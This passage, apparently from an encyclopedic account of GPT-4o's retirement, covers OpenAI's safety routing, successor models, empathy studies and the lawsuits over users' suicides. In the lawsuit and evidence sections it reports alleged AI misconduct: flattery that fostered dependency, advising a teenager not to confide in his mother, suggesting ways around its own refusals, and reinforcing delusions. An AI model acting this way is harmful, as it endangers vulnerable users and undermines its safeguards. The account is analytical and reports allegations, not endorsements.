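It is less clear that cancellations forced the decision. OpenAI has not said how many there were, and Turley said that ChatGPT's usage had grown since the launch. When Heath asked why the company would then pay to run an old model, Turley replied that a good product must serve both average users and the most demanding ones, and that decisions driven by short-term metrics usually ruin products. An executive would be expected to say this, but no published figure contradicts him. It is reasonable to guess that OpenAI acted out of fear of losing subscribers, but this is unconfirmed.

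The reversal was also technically easy. GPT-4o had never stopped running, since developers and subscribers to the more expensive plans still used it. OpenAI needed to find enough chips to serve Plus subscribers and let them select the model again. No one at the company has said that this was the deciding factor, but OpenAI's different treatment of GPT-4.5 suggests that cost helped decide what came back. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o had been the default and probably had many more defenders.

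The router's failure may also have helped the protest. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the failure caused OpenAI to restore the old models, but the timing makes this doubtful. Altman said in the same post that Plus users could keep GPT-4o and that GPT-5 would seem smarter "starting today". If OpenAI had restored GPT-4o because of the fault, repairing the fault would have removed the need to do so.

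A weaker version of this argument is more convincing. OpenAI was asking people to give up GPT-4o for a better model, and GPT-5 malfunctioned on its first day. Even without the fault, some saw little improvement. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was "not noticeably better". OpenAI would have had difficulty telling unhappy subscribers to wait until they came to like it. This is also an inference, since OpenAI cited style and the need for time in its explanations, but not the router.

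Turley's account contains a simpler reason, which is that OpenAI's executives were answering questions on the forum where the complaints were most concentrated. He told Heath that a company has to spend time where its keenest users are because the data may not show how they feel. In August the data had looked good throughout. Yet Altman had said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o, so the model's future depended on the kind of data that had not reflected the protest.

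## Rerouted conversations and newer models with adjustable warmth

Paying subscribers had GPT-4o back in their menu by 12 August 2025, but in late September OpenAI began sending some messages to other models when a conversation turned emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Over the following months, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings that let people make ChatGPT warmer. It later cited these models and settings as reasons it could retire GPT-4o.

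### How the safety routing worked

OpenAI announced the routing on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company planned to use GPT-5's router for safety as well as for hard questions. When the system detected signs of "acute distress", it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, even if the person had selected a different one. OpenAI argued that reasoning models work through the context before they answer. In its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently than other models and were harder to manipulate.

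By 27 September, users had noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley responded that day that OpenAI was testing a system that might "switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or GPT-5" when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (Willison, 2025). Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The news site The Decoder noticed that the scope had widened since the first announcement, from acute distress to sensitive and emotional topics, which include much of what people confide to a chatbot.

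In a hypothetical conversation, a subscriber selects GPT-4o and asks for help with a wedding speech. The system finds nothing sensitive in the request, so GPT-4o writes a draft. The subscriber then mentions that their father died in the spring and that they can't read the paragraph about him without crying. The system detects an emotional topic and passes this message to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, whose reply appears in the same window, perhaps in a noticeably different voice. Next the subscriber asks for a shorter second paragraph. The system finds nothing sensitive in this message, so GPT-4o answers again, presumably with the other model's reply in its conversation history. A subscriber who never asks which model is active may conclude that GPT-4o became colder when they mentioned their father.

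OpenAI's announcements did not specify what the system looked for. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), tried to work it out from 48 exchanges. Technical data attached to the replies showed which model had written them, and some came from an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex's most useful evidence is a pair of messages. GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". (Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot.) Neither message contains any distress, so the system apparently reacted to affection at least once. The exchanges don't establish how often it did so. One person chose all the messages, the two in the pair came at different points in the conversation, and Lex had selected GPT-5, not GPT-4o.

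### Safer answers and unwanted switches

The best evidence for routing is a comparison by clinicians that OpenAI published on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages, some from GPT-4o and some from a newly updated GPT-5. The new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The experts agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

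OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these results do not describe ordinary chats. It reported the reductions without the underlying rates and did not say which model's failures had guided the choice of cases. If it chose cases where GPT-4o had failed, the results would exaggerate the gap between the models. Still, if GPT-5 halves the number of bad replies to suicidal users, that is a strong reason to override someone's choice of model for one message.

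The case is weaker for the first days of routing, because the clinicians judged a version of GPT-5 from early October. In OpenAI's automated tests, the August version scored 27% for desired behaviour in hard mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the update. For emotional reliance, the scores were 50% and 97%. Messages rerouted in September may have gone to a better model than the August one, such as GPT-5 Thinking or the safety variant, but OpenAI's post has no comparable scores for those.

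Many subscribers objected to the secrecy. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and called the model picker "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off, and Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that the model could change without their noticing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, though many experts and other users welcomed the safeguards. Of the #keep4o posts with interpretable content in Wu's collection, 7.91% were mainly about routing and other changes to the model's configuration.

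Turley replied that the system resembled the existing practice of sending hard questions to reasoning models. The comparison is poor for GPT-4o's users, who had deliberately chosen a particular model. His answer about notice was also weak, because people have to suspect a switch before they think to ask about it. OpenAI could have labelled the rerouted replies. A distressed person might react badly to learning that a safety system had rerouted their conversation, but Turley did not raise this objection to labels.

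Some over-reaction was unavoidable. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 50 in every 100,000. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest (both rates are invented), it would find 45 of the 50 messages but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A user whose message was flagged would almost certainly not be suicidal. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a rare disease. But some harmless messages were not flagged by mistake, because the company had defined the target as emotional topics, which included ordinary grief. The rerouting also complicates any count of how many people "used" GPT-4o, including the 0.1% figure of January 2026.

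### Two successors and a set of controls

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 in two versions, Instant for quick answers and Thinking for harder questions. Its launch post, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), described Instant as "warmer by default and more conversational". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users were strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and had rebelled when it changed.

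The launch post showed replies from the old and new models side by side. Asked for relaxation tips, GPT-5 began, "Here are a few simple, effective ways to help ease stress", while GPT-5.1 Instant began, "I've got you, Ron — that's totally normal". Both then listed breathing exercises, music, a walk and a warm shower under headings with emojis. The second pair differed more. A user had spilled coffee before a meeting and was afraid of having looked like an idiot. GPT-5 offered sympathy, then recommended a stain-removal pen and a spare top for the desk drawer. GPT-5.1 Thinking recommended no products and addressed only the embarrassment. OpenAI chose these examples, so they are better evidence of what it was aiming for than of what users usually got.

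Paying subscribers could keep using GPT-5 for three months. OpenAI said this deadline did not affect other legacy models, which then included GPT-4o, but it later retired GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the same day.

GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presented it mainly as a model for spreadsheets, code and other professional work. OpenAI said in its release note, reproduced in Devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse* (2025), that the Instant version kept its predecessor's warmer tone. In January, OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" both models. That is easy to believe of GPT-5.1, but the launch material for GPT-5.2 supports only the claim that OpenAI kept its earlier changes.

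In the same January announcement, OpenAI promised to address "overly cautious or preachy responses". On 10 February, three days before GPT-4o's retirement, it gave GPT-5.2 Instant what it called a more measured tone. Altman said this was "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

Users could also adjust the style of whichever model they had. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI expanded the preset personalities to eight "base styles": Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Friendly was a revised version of the earlier Listener. OpenAI's help page on personalities shows how each might answer someone who is worried because a friend read their message an hour ago and has not replied. The Efficient answer begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly answer is that the user is probably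 overthinking it, "but that's not a moral failing".

Finer controls reached a limited number of users in November, and OpenAI announced their general release on 19 December, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* compares two replies to a request for job interview tips. The warmer reply includes "You've got this" and the less warm one starts "Preparation should include company research", but the advice is nearly the same. A reporter who tried the controls for TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* found that they changed ChatGPT's tone instantly.

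### Why a setting may not recreate GPT-4o

OpenAI does not explain how the settings work internally. Its help page says that a saved memory or a custom instruction can override a personality, which suggests that a setting adds instructions to the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. If so, GPT-5.2 set to Friendly would still be the same model, with the same tendencies in when it gives advice, when it refuses and how long its responses are.

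The settings also have a narrow scope. VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5* quotes Fidji Simo of OpenAI as saying that the presets change the model's style but not its capabilities. According to the help page, a personality does not change the safety rules and may not apply to text that a user asks ChatGPT to write. Someone who missed GPT-4o as a confidant could try Friendly, but the setting may do nothing for someone who missed GPT-4o's fiction.

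*PROOF-Gen* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, offers a small example of how persistent a model's habits can be. A "cheatsheet" given to GPT-4o to help it complete tasks changed which tools it used but barely changed how it wrote. Its median message was 253 characters with the cheatsheet and 268 without it. On matched tasks, GPT-5.1's median was 965. However, the cheatsheet was meant to improve tool use, so the experiment cannot show how well GPT-4o would have followed a request to write differently.

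A precise instruction can change a model's behaviour a lot. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refrain from offering solutions when someone wants to be heard. GPT-5 did badly. When the researchers told it to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked, its score rose by 3.46 points on a ten-point scale, to 9.32. Two other AI judges found a clear improvement, but less than half as large. So a user may be able to get a missing behaviour back by naming it precisely. A request for "more warmth" covers a sincere, kind and friendly tone, but doesn't tell the model to stop offering solutions.

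### Keeman and Keeman's test of empathy

Users had said that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, set out to measure this and expected GPT-4o to score higher. They tested GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot and GPT-5-mini, a small GPT-5-generation model. They also kept the results from o4-mini, a reasoning model that a configuration error had substituted for GPT-4o in an early run.

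A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. They included a recent bereavement, a teenager looking for an AI friend and a user who tries to guilt-trip the chatbot into giving medical advice. Each scenario had ten fixed user messages, in which the user confided a problem, pressed for advice, grew attached or dependent, and finally raised a new worry before the conversation resolved. Every model received the same short system prompt, with instructions to be supportive and to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". With five runs per scenario, each of the three models produced 70 conversations, for a total of 2,100 replies.

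EmpathyC, an automated system, used an AI model to score every reply from 1 to 10, taking into account the conversation so far. "Empathy" meant being attuned to the user's feelings, including validating them and reflecting them back. "Advice safety" meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional questions to professionals. The overall score weighted crisis detection (30%) and advice safety (20%) most heavily.

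| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

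The differences in empathy had a p-value of 0.115, meaning that differences at least this large would occur 11.5% of the time if the models performed alike. That probability is too high to conclude that the models differed, and GPT-4o had the lowest average of the three. The clear differences were in crisis detection, where GPT-5-mini did better, and in advice safety, where GPT-4o did better.

The averages obscure some poor replies. In the scenario of a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. With a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. GPT-4o did better when a user with panic attacks wanted advice, scoring 9.68 for advice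 safety compared with GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o because it was erratic: users would remember its occasional flashes of insight and overlook its failures. This is speculation, since the study had no human participants, and their figures fit it poorly. GPT-4o was far more variable than GPT-5-mini in detecting crises, but only slightly more variable in empathy (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63). The model with the most variable empathy was o4-mini, which did not inspire similar devotion. They answer that few people chatted with o4-mini, which may be true but leaves the theory untested.

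The study also has more basic limits. Nobody has yet checked EmpathyC's scores against human experts' ratings, and the first author owns the company that makes it. The scripted users could not react to what a model said. With 14 scenarios and scores bunched near 9, the test could easily miss a small difference in empathy, so "statistically indistinguishable" does not mean the models were equally empathetic. The prompt also told every model to be warm, which may have evened out the difference in default manner that users were complaining about.

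The choice of models matters most. The people who protested compared the 2025 ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, which had been through several rounds of further training, with the full GPT-5 and its successors. Keeman and Keeman tested an older model related to that GPT-4o and a smaller model related to the full GPT-5. Their results are evidence against the general claim that OpenAI's newer models cannot respond with empathy, but they provide little evidence about whether one particular ChatGPT model felt colder than another.

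### Other comparisons, and what "cold" may mean

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, one of the models OpenAI offered in its place. The paper's main experiment trained people to comfort an AI that played someone in trouble. An AI judge added points for drawing the other person out, validating their feelings and showing understanding, and subtracted them for giving unsolicited advice, making self-centred replies and dismissing feelings. People's scores before training ranged from −11 to 12. GPT-4o scored 8.57 and GPT-5.1 scored 11.27, with GPT-4o giving more advice.

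Huang and colleagues compared the original GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, a contemporary of GPT-4o, in short conversations about grief, loneliness and similar troubles. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on holding back advice and offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often. But it was slightly better at acknowledging people's feelings in specific terms, and its average across all nine measures was only 0.32 lower. A later model, GPT-5.4, reversed most of the decline.

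Chinese-language tests in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) showed the same pattern. A woman said her husband had come home late and without a gift for their candlelit anniversary dinner. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a range of solutions. It ranked last for empathetic understanding, though it was compared with other companies' models, not with GPT-4o.

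*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) is best ignored as evidence that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. It gave GPT-5 a warmth score of zero and GPT-4o 0.07, and treated such differences as objective support for users' complaints. But GPT-5's replies in that test had an average length of 8, against 1,018 for GPT-4o, so its score probably reflects nearly empty replies.

A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote in August that the previous model "felt warmer—like a friend of my heart". Of the behaviours measured, GPT-5's quick move to problem-solving best matches such reports. It acknowledged the feeling, then gave advice while the person was still upset. That would strike many people as cold even if the acknowledgement itself scored well. The match is loose, because the clearest figures compare GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. It also fits the GPT-5 of August to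 November 2025 much better than GPT-5.1, which gave less advice than GPT-4o in Kumar and colleagues' test.

Some of the coldness was probably deliberate. OpenAI's October post includes a sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI over real people, in which the chatbot says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". This reply meets the company's standard for emotional reliance, but a person who thought of GPT-4o as a partner could easily hear it as a rejection. From late September, the routing could produce a reply like this in a conversation where the user had selected GPT-4o.

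## The lawsuits over GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users

On 26 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o became available to subscribers again, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged him. More than a dozen similar suits have followed. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether GPT-4o was defective or whether it caused anyone's death or illness.

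### The cases and where they stand

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which both specialise in suing technology companies, filed seven suits in one day. Their clients claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative, as Fortune (2025) reported. Together with the Raines' suit, that made eight:

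| Case | Alleged harm | County court |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Death of Adam Raine, 16 | San Francisco |
| Lacey | Death of Amaurie Lacey, 17 | San Francisco |
| Enneking | Death of Joshua Enneking, 26 | San Francisco |
| Shamblin | Death of Zane Shamblin, 23 | Los Angeles |
| Fox | Death of Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Los Angeles |
| Irwin | Delusions and suicidal thoughts of Jacob Irwin, 30 | San Francisco |
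| Madden | Delusions and suicidal thoughts of Hannah Madden, 32 | Los Angeles |
| Brooks | Delusions of Allan Brooks, 48 | Los Angeles |

All eight plaintiffs claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. The families of the dead also claim wrongful death. Four of those families argue that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, which would help them prove negligence. The Shamblins also allege manslaughter.

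On 3 February 2026, a judge granted the November plaintiffs' request to coordinate the cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers 12 cases, which now share one judge for evidence and preliminary arguments but need not be tried together. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. They probably had the most to lose, because their case was the oldest and the order paused all 12 until a new judge took over.

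One of the four additional cases came from the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. The estate is also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. In another case, Stephanie Gray is suing over the death of her 40-year-old son, Austin Gordon. As Futurism reported in January 2026, she alleges that he died after OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back, so her case concerns the restoration as well as the original release. The other two cases, DeCruise and Jacquez, began in San Diego and Alameda counties.

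The son's estate is suing separately in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on fault.

More plaintiffs have since sued. On 6 May 2026, a plaintiff named Hebert filed a complaint alleging psychological harm between March and August 2025. Tech Observer describes the alleged harm as an "iatrogenic spiral", meaning that the product itself caused or worsened it. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The lawyers expect these suits to join the coordinated proceeding, but they did not specify in the announcement which model each person had used.

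The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

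Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated cases. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, and they also object to its collection of children's data and to AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Only one part of the suits clearly overlaps with the dispute over GPT-4o. The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models, and their imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company manipulated users into dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Because the suits concern ChatGPT as a whole, counting them as eight more cases about GPT-4o would be misleading.

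### The Raines' argument

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it, according to his parents' complaint. He died on 11 April 2025.

The Raines first allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to create psychological dependency, through a memory that stored intimate details, human-sounding expressions of empathy, flattery that affirmed whatever their son felt, and replies that invited another message. ChatGPT was also available at any hour. They say it gradually replaced people who could have helped him, and at one point advised him not to confide in his mother.

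The Raines argue that proper testing would have revealed the danger. They allege that OpenAI moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. They say that when safety staff asked for more time to try to provoke dangerous replies, Altman personally overruled them. They also say that the company mostly tested replies to single messages, although the danger to Adam built up over months of conversation.

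The Raines' claim that OpenAI ignored warnings relies largely on the company's own monitoring. By their count, its automated system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The weekly number of flagged messages rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. Nobody intervened, and ChatGPT never ended a conversation. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have made it do so, since the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

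In October 2025, the family amended the complaint to allege intentional misconduct, saying OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on suicide. In May 2024, it allegedly replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about suicide with one to continue them supportively. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide from its list of prohibited subjects and told the model only to take care with it.

Adam's parents claim that he died because a chatbot designed to hold his attention isolated him, supplied information that a safer one would have withheld, and continued the conversations as warning signs accumulated. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

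### What OpenAI denies and what it has admitted

In a court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that his full chat history showed a different picture from the extracts in the complaint. According to the company, ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people around him had not responded when he reached out. OpenAI also said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release.

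OpenAI argued in its legal defence that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family replies that ChatGPT suggested ways around its own refusals. If this is in the logs, the misuse argument is much weaker, because OpenAI would be blaming a teenager for following its product's advice.

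Both sides' counts could be true. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. It could also have recommended help 100 times. A jury would need to know what else was in those replies and what ChatGPT said in Adam's last weeks.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. This supports the family's general point about testing, but OpenAI did not concede that its safeguards had degraded in Adam's conversations or that it was legally at fault.

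### Proving a defect

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Alternatively, a plaintiff can show that the design contributed to the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

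ChatGPT's memory shows how the second test might work. It is useful to someone planning a long project, but possibly dangerous to someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about the same despair. OpenAI would emphasise the first user. The plaintiffs would answer that the company could have kept the memory and still made ChatGPT end the second user's conversations or alert someone. Such alternatives also have drawbacks, because a person in crisis may feel abandoned if the chatbot stops talking.

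To prove failure to warn, plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users would not recognise, and that a warning would have made a difference. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the cases to be coordinated, they wrote that all eight involved "the same version of that product", but GPT-4o changed several times under one name. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the notoriously flattering update of April 2025, so that update cannot have affected him. In his last two weeks, he may have used the late-March version, which Altman also described as too sycophantic. Zane Shamblin died in July, long after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, rightly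 cautions that the lawyers' request is a partisan document.

OpenAI may also avoid some of these questions by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. Strict liability, which does not require a plaintiff to prove carelessness, applies to products, and OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The negligence claims could continue even if that argument succeeded. Two other possible defences are the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields online companies from liability for what other people post. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) treats both as open questions. Section 230 looks like the weaker defence because ChatGPT writes its own replies.

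The nearest precedent is a case against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over a teenager's death. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed design-defect claims to proceed, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. According to Mondaq, the question of whether the chatbot was a product remained open.

### Why chat logs may not settle causation

Under California law, a defect must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It generally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. It does not have to be the only cause, and a defendant is also responsible for harm to an unusually vulnerable person. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not defeat his parents' claim, but they make it harder to show that he would have lived if not for the defect.

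Suicide raises an additional difficulty because courts have often treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant can be liable if the injury left the person unable to control the impulse. The court was more willing to impose liability where the defendant had intended to cause serious mental distress. This helps explain why the families describe addiction, delusion and deliberate design as well as bad advice.

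Chat logs are excellent evidence of what the model wrote and what OpenAI's systems detected, but much poorer evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Around 4 a.m. on the day he died, Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot replied with an affectionate farewell. A jury would be very unlikely to find that reply safe, but it would still have to decide whether a better reply, that night or months earlier, would have saved him. It would need evidence from outside the chat to decide that, such as medical records, testimony from friends and family, and psychiatrists' opinions about his state of mind.

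The number of suicides among ChatGPT users and a handful of terrible transcripts are little help in determining whether the chatbot raises or lowers the risk of suicide. The World Health Organization estimated that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025 had died at that rate, there would have been about 70,000 suicides among them in a year, with or without the chatbot. Some of those people would have discussed their plans with it. Even a 1% change in risk due to ChatGPT would mean about 700 more or fewer deaths a year.

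### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often such conversations occur, in the same post as the clinicians' comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. OpenAI gave only percentages. The last column shows how many people each percentage represents out of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
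|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding up the last column could count some people more than once. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

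OpenAI based the estimates on detailed descriptions of each kind of distress, and of good and bad replies to it, which it wrote with mental health professionals. It then used automated tools to look for matching conversations in ChatGPT's real traffic. The company warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improved. Because these conditions are so rare, a small error in detection can greatly change the estimates. Outsiders cannot check the figures without access to the conversations.

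OpenAI estimated that its October update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real traffic by about 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and 80% for emotional reliance. On deliberately difficult conversations about suicide, automated graders judged 91% of the updated model's replies satisfactory, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. These figures compare versions of GPT-5. The clinicians' comparison included GPT-4o and favoured the updated GPT-5. All of these tests graded replies and did not measure whether fewer users came to harm.

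Having estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, OpenAI will struggle to call such use unforeseeable, at least from October 2025. For the deaths earlier that year, plaintiffs have to show what OpenAI knew or should have known at the time, and the flagged messages in Adam's account are better evidence of that. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people may turn to it because they are already in distress.

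### Independent evidence of harm and benefit

The outside tests described earlier support the claim that GPT-4o could be hazardous. Kirgis and colleagues found that it reinforced a simulated user's delusions much more than GPT-5 did, and in Keeman and Keeman's study it sometimes missed a teenager's crisis. Neither experiment put a real person at risk. The results make the plaintiffs' accounts of the model's behaviour more credible, but they don't show how often that behaviour injures people.

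*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. However, participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the study is only partly independent.

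Some people credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group and could not include anyone the app had failed, but it is still a reason to take seriously the GPT-4o users who say the same.

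The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot designed for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave some of 210 adults access to their team's chatbot, Therabot, and put the rest on a waiting list. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, a larger improvement than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in when someone was at risk. Nobody did this for GPT-4o's users, so the trial is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o helped them, but it does show that a chatbot can comfort people while staff watch for danger.

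## The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. The original GPT-5, whose retirement OpenAI had announced earlier, would be removed the same day. Users protested, as they had in August 2025, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

### The announcement

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o "deserves special context" and devoted most of the post to it. It said it was acting now because GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the new style controls already offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the popular ones. It published no usage figures for the other models on the list.

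The first reason soon became less convincing. On 11 March, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, 26 days after it removed GPT-4o. It had promoted GPT-5.1 as the warmer model, and subscribers who had chosen it to replace GPT-4o had to switch again.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February, the day after subscribers' three extra months with GPT-5 ran out, and seems to have added the model to a removal it had already scheduled. Many users instead took the date, the day before Valentine's Day, as a cruel joke on people who had romantic relationships with GPT-4o. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) connected it to a deadline that Senator Elizabeth Warren had set for OpenAI to answer questions about its finances.

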